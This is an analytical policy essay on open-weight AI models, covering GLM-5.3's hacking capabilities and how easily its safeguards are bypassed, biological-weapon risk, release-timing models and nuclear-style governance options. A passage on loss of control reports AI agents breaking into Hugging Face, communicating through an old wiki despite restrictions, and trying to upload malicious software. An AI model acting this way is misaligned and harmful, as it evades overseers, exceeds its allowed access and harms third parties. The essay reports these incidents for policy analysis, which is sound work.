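Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights later that month. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

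Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding flaws in code and confirming that they were real, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent at turning flaws into working attacks, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Defenders also build test attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, but they can often repair a flaw without one. Attackers need a working attack, so GLM-5.3 was weaker at the task that matters more to them.

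Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could use the model too.

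The open model GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos, at hacking in less than five months, when Anthropic had expected other companies to take 6 to 12 months. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports one comparison in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The headline *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) is therefore right about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't fit Mythos 5, which was well ahead on Z.ai's own figures.

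Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to make open models look dangerous. However, its findings about GLM-5.3's ability agree with Z.ai's own warning and with CAISI, which 12 days earlier had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The finding about safeguards is less important, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. It mainly concerns casual users who would give up after a refusal.

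Anthropic's report renewed the argument between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei over open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, replied on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it, and argued that this weakened the case for a ban. The absence of known attacks is some evidence that the model did not give criminals an immediate and overwhelming advantage, but it is poor evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and victims seldom learn which software an attacker used.

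Lambert was less confident by the end of the month. In late October companies disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when AI's risks to cybersecurity started to materialise. He said the emergency teams who deal with such flaws were strained, and thought this looked like the system working. Disclosed flaws have been found and reported, often before any criminal used them. The disclosures therefore show that AI had sped up the search for flaws, but they don't show whether open models were responsible or whether attackers gained more than defenders.

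Uren (2026) argued in a Lawfare newsletter in June that advances in open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, since the best open model in June matched a closed model from February, not Mythos. The delay also had some value, because Anthropic's chosen partners used the months before GLM-5.3 to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, though finding a flaw protects people only once the software's owner fixes it.

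### What novices can do in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are a more direct route to mass casualties than hacking, but the evidence about them is more limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

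The trial is valuable because it measured people's hands-on work, while most tests only measure how well a model answers questions. But a trial with 153 participants can miss a moderate effect. If 50 per cent of people succeeded without AI and 65 per cent succeeded with it, a standard statistical test on two equal groups would detect the difference only about half the time. The result also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills that novices lack and might gain more from good advice.

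Models have improved since. AISI reports that they now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed. Help with failed experiments could be especially useful to novices, who may not know what went wrong. The safety organisation SaferAI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. These are still written tests, which may overstate what a novice can achieve in a laboratory. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 added little risk from novices, but it can't show whether the same is true of the models of 2026.

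Wide access also helps defenders less in biology than in computing. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to users within days, but making a vaccine and giving it to a population takes much longer. An argument for openness based on software fixes therefore does not apply to biological weapons, which Mark Zuckerberg also treats as an exception.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model reduces danger only if it delays somebody dangerous. Commey built a mathematical framework around this point, with three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek the same capability through theft, distillation, foreign models or other routes. Opportunists would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some with few resources.

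Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment, given by a yearly rate λ (lambda). The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is then exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. Releasing the model gives everyone the capability at once, so it makes a difference only in the cases where the group would still have lacked it. If the capability is worth q to the group, release adds on average

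q · exp(−λt)

to what the group can do at time t. Commey uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who would wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait about 1.43 years. With q set to 1 for every group, the formula gives:

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists with no substitute |
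|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

On these figures, withholding a model hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers. It doesn't hinder a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. This is a serious argument for release, because the people most able to cause a catastrophe may also be the best able to find a substitute.

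It does not settle the choice, because it leaves out how much harm each group does with the capability it gains. If a unit of capability caused as much harm in any attacker's hands as it prevented in a defender's, release would add 1.39 units of harm and 0.50 of protection after one year. If opportunists did only a tenth as much harm per unit, the two sides would be almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. The answer depends on how dangerous opportunists are, which nobody has measured.

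Differences in how fast each group finds substitutes can also reverse the comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), so after a year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders. In another, the adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, and release still adds slightly more to the adversaries.

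Commey chose the rates of 0.95 and 0.70 to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. AISI's gap of four to seven months doesn't establish these rates either, because a particular group can't necessarily use a comparable model as soon as it appears. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips. Few small hospitals or lone criminals own that many, though both could rent a copy from a hosting company.

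The calculation also treats the groups' searches for a substitute as independent. In 2026 the most likely substitute for a closed model was another company's open release, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. In that case, withholding the first model delays both groups equally, and the supposed disadvantage for defenders mostly disappears. The remaining question is which group can put the model to use faster.

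### The odds of a useful head start

A developer can try to delay only the attackers by giving a model to chosen defenders first and publishing it later. This protects people only if the defenders have protections in place before the model is published and before the attackers find a substitute.

Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ (tau) the number of years until publication. The chance of success follows in three steps:

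- The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μ · exp(−μt) · dt.
- The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is exp(−λt).
- Multiplying these gives μ · exp(−(μ+λ)t) · dt, and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives the total:

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if publication never happened. The second is the chance that either side has finished by the publication date.

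Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), the developer publishes after six months (τ = 0.5), and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95. The first part is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52 per cent. It rises to about 60 per cent with Commey's faster rate for defenders, 2.5.

Speeding up the defenders helps more than lengthening their head start. Doubling the head start from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 52 to 64 per cent, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74 per cent. If the defenders are slow and the adversaries fast, even an unlimited head start may be almost useless. Commey gives a case in which it could succeed only one time in nine.

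Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on its safeguards. If it had instead given defenders the model for those two weeks, the chance of success would have been about 7 per cent at the rates in the first example. A delay that short might improve a model's safeguards, but it leaves little time to repair the world's software.

The formula describes a single group of defenders, the organisations the developer chose, and leaves out failed repairs and leaked copies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations but estimated that hundreds of thousands would need such tools. Even if all 200 had finished in time, the rest would have had to rely on repairs that reached them through software they shared with those 200.

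### Which policy does best?

Commey then compared four policies by adding up each one's benefits and subtracting the expected harm. To see how the answer depends on the assumptions, Commey varied 13 of them together in 2,048 combinations, first over a reference range and then over wider and narrower ones:

| Policy | When it does best | Share of combinations won, reference range | Share won, wider range |
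|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse by opportunists, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights | Higher misuse | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Severe misuse and slow adversaries | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7 per cent of the combinations in the narrow range and 32.3 per cent in the wide one. It wins only 2.5 per cent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the reference range for casual misuse, but 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter.

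Safeguards that skilled people can remove can still be worth having, because they deter some opportunists. Commey starts from the assumption that safeguards prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse and make defenders' work 13 per cent less effective. The 62 per cent figure looks optimistic for a model if simple techniques defeat its safeguards as often as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3.

Commey assumes how bad an irreversible loss would be rather than calculating it, which is the most important limitation for judging catastrophe. The starting value for open weights with safeguards is 0.38, in units that have no real-world scale. At that value, immediate release with safeguards beats permanent control by about 0.35. The two would be equal at 0.73, a little less than double the starting value. At about three times the starting value, permanent control would also beat giving the model to defenders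 first. Somebody who fears that a release could contribute to a pandemic might reasonably choose a much larger number, and somebody who considers this far-fetched might choose almost zero. Either person can use Commey's framework to work out what follows from their view, but not to determine who is right.

The totals also combine safety with other benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. When Commey increases those benefits, the share of combinations in which controlled access comes out best falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent. So an open release can come out best overall while making catastrophe more likely, because its effects on power and convenience can offset the added risk in the total. Controlled access can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a government takes over the company that controls the model. Commey sets this harm at zero in the starting case but varies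 it in the others.

### How openness could prevent harm

Open weights may reduce the risk of catastrophe by helping researchers understand AI models. Some research into what happens inside a model requires its weights, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this among the main benefits of openness. Staff of the AI developer Z.ai helped write it, but AISI, which does not sell models, also says that its researchers depend on open weights for some safety work.

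This benefit doesn't always require the newest model. Researchers can learn a lot about how models work from one that is a year old and no longer adds much risk. To study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, they need access to those models, but a developer could give the weights to a few hundred researchers without publishing them.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that openness helps defence because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Saxe adds that attackers have had AI capable of writing convincing scam messages for several years, and it has not transformed how they work.

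Those advantages are real, but most of them do not depend on open weights. Saxe wants developers to make their best closed models widely available, with staff who watch for abuse, and expects attackers to avoid such models because they would be caught. If that is right, hosting a powerful model for everyone would help defenders more than attackers, while releasing its weights would give attackers a version that nobody monitors. Saxe also supports more open releases, partly because it would be risky for American companies to abandon the market for open models, but that reason has more to do with competition with China than with preventing attacks.

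The best example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, and running the model on its own computers kept that evidence from outside companies. An essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when guardrails go wrong*, cites this as a clear example of why open models make defence easier.

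The July incident does show that a closed model's safeguards can block a defender who urgently needs help. Commey cautions that nobody ran a proper comparison, so it isn't known how often closed models refuse such work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a tested model of their own in reserve. A defender could also get such a model under a private agreement, though in July GLM-5.2 was available immediately and without anyone's permission.

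### Does openness spread the risk of losing control?

Keeping a model's weights private is evidently not enough to keep the model under control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. OpenAI's investigation concluded that the main cause was an internal research model the company was testing with reduced safeguards. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other cases at OpenAI, in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions and tried to upload malicious software to a public software library. Anthropic had incidents too.

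*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because it found no substantial evidence that open release makes the danger worse than closed release does. It says it would add the risk if such evidence appeared. Z.ai has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The evidence is also lacking partly because the models behind the worst incidents were more capable than any open model available at the time.

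Open release would still add places where someone could lose control of a model, and the framework lists two further problems under accidents. People who fine-tune an open model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training. And when many products depend on the same open model, a flaw in it affects all of them, and the developer can't make anyone install a fix. A flaw in a popular closed model also affects many people, but the company can fix every copy at once.

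The response to an incident would also differ. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, staff to study them, and outside investigators asking questions. Someone running a downloaded model at home might have no records and might not want to report an accident.

An AI that escaped human control would be most dangerous if it were more capable than the systems available to stop it. An open model five months behind the best closed ones would face defenders with better models, and it would need a large supply of chips to run many copies of itself. On present evidence, losing control of the strongest unreleased models inside a company seems the greater danger. That could change if open models caught up with the best closed ones, or if a model well behind them could do severe damage before anyone reacted.

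The uncertainty is itself a reason to hesitate before publishing the most capable models, because a developer can still publish a closed model later but cannot take back one that proves dangerous after publication. Waiting does leave defenders and researchers without the model in the meantime. It is easier to justify when the developer uses the time to test the model and help defenders prepare, and harder when a comparable open model is already available.

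## What lies between open release and control by a few?

A developer with a dangerous model has more choices than publishing its weights or picking every user itself. People have proposed at least six arrangements in between, and each has a rough counterpart in the nuclear record:

| Arrangement | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
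| Open release below a danger threshold | The 20 per cent line for highly enriched uranium | Older abilities spread, the newest stay with a few | Lower if tests catch dangerous models |
| Defenders first, everyone later | Technical reports for cleared engineers in the 1950s | Concentrated for a few months | Lower if defenders finish in time |
| Hosted access under public rules | The IAEA's fuel bank | Users gain rights but not control | Lower, because the host can cut people off |
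| Benefits in return for restraint | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Narrows gaps in benefits more than in control | Lower if members keep their promises |
| Controls built into chips | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Depends on who holds the keys | Lower for attacks that need many chips |
| An international authority | The Authority proposed in 1946 | More even among countries, but one body holds a great deal | Fewer races, but one large point of failure |

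The Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union to join, so one test of an arrangement is whether it does any good when a rival refuses. The plan's designers never settled who would supervise the Authority, so another test is who controls the people in charge.

### Publishing models below a threshold

In a tiered system, developers publish the weights of models that pass safety tests and restrict the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for such a system, with release decisions based on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

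Somebody has to decide where the tiers begin. As Gomes explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, it takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

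Regulators can check this figure fairly easily, much as an inspector can measure enrichment, but it measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger the model poses. Gomes points out that removing a model's safety training takes so little computing power that the person who does it takes on none of a provider's duties. Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring the danger, though they can miss some capabilities.

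Tiers work badly if a rival refuses to use them. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and GLM-5.3 was nearly an example. Developers also mostly evaluate their own models. In 2025 Meta published its most advanced open models without publicly showing how they measured up to its own safety framework. An outside body could set the threshold and run the tests, but it would then decide which companies could publish.

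### A head start for defenders

A developer that gives a model to defenders first and publishes it later concentrates power for months instead of years. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a model to defenders but did not publish it later. The US Atomic Energy Commission did something loosely similar in the 1950s when it gave some reports only to engineers with a limited clearance, but those engineers were building an industry rather than defending one.

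Giving defenders a head start works better than tiered access when a rival refuses to take part. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 cut the defenders' head start short, but it did not undo the repairs they had already made. A head start would help less in biology, where defences take much longer to build.

ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carried a CNBC report, said in July that the White House had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves who got access first. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, so the extent of its control is disputed. Unlike a company, a government answers to voters, but it also has more ways to reward its friends and punish its critics.

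### Public rules for hosted access

A company could publish the conditions for using a powerful model and accept everyone who meets them. CFG, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, compares this to restricted medical databases, though it says AI would need careful new rules. Customers could use the model but still wouldn't have their own copy. But the company would find it harder to turn away a competitor or a critic, especially if rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the company.

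The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019, shows how such rules can work. It is a small and very late version of the bank Eisenhower proposed. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from it if its normal supply has failed, it accepts full inspection, and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about diversion. Suppliers cannot add further conditions for political reasons.

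Hosted access reduces the risk of catastrophe as long as the host watches for abuse and nobody steals the weights. It still works if a rival refuses to do the same, but the rival may draw customers away. Uren reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American export order of June 2026 and advertised it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but the order gave the company a good sales pitch.

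The same order exposed the main weakness of eligibility rules, which is that a company's published rules protect customers from the company but not from its government. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic withdrew the two affected models from everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Customers need a law that binds the government, or a second host in another country, to protect them from such orders.

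### Benefits in return for restraint

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* borrows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain of help in return for restraint. Members that share hosted access or chips can withhold further help from a country that breaks its promises, but sharing weights gives up that leverage, as Canada did with the CIRUS reactor.

Many countries need such help. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres with suitable AI chips in only 30 countries. Most other countries must run small models on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign company.

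A rival can undercut this bargain by giving away something similar with no conditions, much as Canada offered India easier terms than the United States did. China already gives away AI models this way. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A country that can download a Chinese model has little reason to accept inspection in return for an American one, unless the American model is much better or comes with scarce chips.

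Countries that use free models may still become dependent on the suppliers. An essay in Lawfare compares these models to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied abroad about twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on one supplier, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model keeps working without its maker, so a country that relies on Chinese models depends on their makers mainly for the next release.

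Under O'Keefe's plan, the countries with the chips would decide who had earned a share. Recipients would have more say if the agreement fixed the terms in advance and an independent body judged whether anyone had broken them. Otherwise a few rich countries could use the plan to reward loyalty, as suppliers did with civil reactors.

### Locks inside the chips

Chip makers could build some of the rules into the hardware. Gomes favours this approach and describes several mechanisms, including a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A chip would keep a secure record of the training it performed for inspectors to check, and would not run very large jobs that lacked such a record. Other mechanisms could confirm which country a chip is in.

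Such controls might allow people to publish weights more freely, because somebody could still monitor the computers that run them at large scale. Like any limit on chips, they would do little to stop someone who needs to run only one copy of a model, particularly on an old chip without the controls. Gomes accepts that a working scheme would have to solve the problems of older hardware, checking at scale and civil liberties. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also relied on a technical safeguard, denatured fuel, before anyone had shown that it worked.

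A rival that makes its own chips can stay outside the scheme. That would weaken the scheme but not make it useless, since the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. The greater difficulty is that locks on chips could give one government power over other countries' data centres, similar to the way the coded locks that Kennedy ordered in 1962 kept American bombs under American command. Designers could reduce that danger by making any change to the rules require keys held by several countries, so that no single country could switch off the others' data centres.

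### An international authority for AI

The most ambitious proposals would put the strongest AI under an international body, but they differ in what that body would do.

- **Build the models.** In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, much as the 1946 Authority would have been the only lawful maker of fissile material.
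- **Certify countries.** Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in the same year that an international organisation check whether each country regulates its AI developers properly. Members could refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed, or to sell them chips.
- **Stop the most dangerous work.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the size of training runs and have inspectors track the chips.

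The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, focuses on how countries could reach an agreement. It wants them to call a constituent assembly, modelled on the convention that wrote the American constitution, which could approve a treaty without unanimous consent. No single country could then block the text, but a country that objected could still refuse to join, just as the Soviet Union stayed out of the Baruch Plan after a vote of ten to none in its favour.

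A consortium with a monopoly does worst if a rival refuses to join, because its members would stop their own work while the outsider continued. Certification does better because members can use trade to pressure outsiders. That pressure would be much weaker against China, the country that matters most, because it has its own chips and a large home market.

Certification is again the safer design on the question of control. An inspectorate with no models of its own can be unfair or ineffective, but it can't use superhuman AI to overpower its members. A consortium could, as could any government or staff faction that captured it. Supporters of a consortium can answer that rivalry between companies may be more dangerous than a single careful laboratory. Even then, members would need independent inspectors and the ability to shut the laboratory down, and that ability is hard to guarantee if the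 laboratory has by far the best AI.

The United States and China have begun with a much smaller step. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Where governments stood in December 2026

American policy was stricter on closed models than on open ones. An executive order in June let the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed companies a framework with the details but did not publish it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that developers would voluntarily submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing, while American open-weight models were exempt.

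The exemption looks backwards if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, since a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. But the best American open models were less capable, and officials indicated that they might review open models that made a breakthrough. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Secret rules make it hard to control the controller, because nobody outside the government can tell whether it is following them.

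Congress was considering a draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Officials had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, but by mid-November had not restricted their models. They were discussing a milder step, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The Business Software Alliance was defending open models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026).

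China was moving towards tiered rules for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected the government to let companies release basic models freely, to review frontier models for security, and to keep the most sensitive models in China. They see China's support for open weights as partly a response to its shortage of computing power, since Chinese chip makers can design their chips to run an open model. In July, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models. One option was to bar public release of the most advanced ones.

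On 16 October China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and APIs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who says the draft prohibits the export of "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. The newspaper itself describes a narrower prohibition, mentioning models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure.

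*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) called the draft a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. Two weeks earlier, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had predicted that the country's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. The draft, whose public consultation closed on 15 November, does not ban open release, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. But if China limits downloads and keeps selling hosted access, foreign customers will become users of its best models rather than holders, as Iran is with its Russian reactor at Bushehr.

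The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers can't easily monitor open models after release, so the Act's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. The Commission could order a company to stop offering an open model in Europe, but it couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

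Britain wants an international agreement before a law of its own. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both G20 members, so they would take part in the talks. None of the four subjects directly settles who may publish a model's weights, though independent checks could apply to both open and closed models.

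### Could a government ban open weights?

A government can stop a domestic company from publishing a new model much more easily than it can stop people from using one that is already public, because few companies can train a frontier model and officials can act before the release. According to Tech Policy Press, the Chinese government could certainly block a release. An American ban would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

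American officials have talked more about banning Chinese models, though the United States cannot keep China from publishing them. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that such a ban might be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. Large companies would probably obey a ban, but a criminal with a private copy would ignore it. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its few Chinese models through approved American hosts, which the government could order to remove them.

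A ban on use would therefore mostly stop legitimate users. It might make American companies less dependent on China, but it would reduce competition and do little to prevent catastrophe. Licence terms are no better at stopping determined users. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese researchers adapted a Meta model for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A government would have a better chance of limiting dangerous use through the hosting companies and data centres that run the largest models.

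Bans can also lead people to use a technology in secret. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. An employee who breaks an office rule risks much less than a company that breaks a national law, so the figure probably overstates how many would evade a government ban. But it supports Gomes' argument that restrictions work better when people have an approved alternative.

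### Would the privilege become permanent?

All these schemes give somebody the right to withhold what others want. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that this could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Temporary safety rules may last because insiders benefit from them.

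The nuclear record supports this objection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated their promise to pursue disarmament, and the other members gave up the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament.

Designers of an AI scheme could try to avoid this by putting the burden of proof on those who want to keep a restriction. For example, a model might become open after a year unless an independent body found that publishing it would still add serious risk. The release of a comparable open model elsewhere would be strong evidence against such a finding. This rule would not help with a model whose danger never fades, and members could remove the time limit, as the treaty's members did in 1995. But it would end many restrictions by default,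 which the treaty never did.

### Would the rules come too late?

The opposite objection is that open models catch up within months, before any rule can matter. Governments took more than two decades to get from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time they agree on a threshold for today's models, several companies might have published models above it.

This is a strong argument against negotiating over a particular model, but a weaker one against building institutions for later models. A company can start a defender-first scheme in weeks, and a few months' delay helps if defenders use it to make repairs. The gap could also widen if China adopts its draft controls, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. There may be more time to make rules for biology than there has been for hacking, if the laboratory trial's result for novices still holds.

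Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes instead from the narrow gap that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. That would give honest users a better choice and could reduce accidents, but attackers could still choose a less safe model or remove the American model's safeguards.

The two objections can't both be fully right about the same model. If competitors publish an equivalent within five months, the privilege is short, and if the privilege lasts for years, the rules did not come too late. Both could be right about the technology as a whole, because a few companies could stay ahead while each dangerous ability still reached everyone a few months later. The restrictions would then leave power concentrated and prevent little harm, unless defenders used each delay well.
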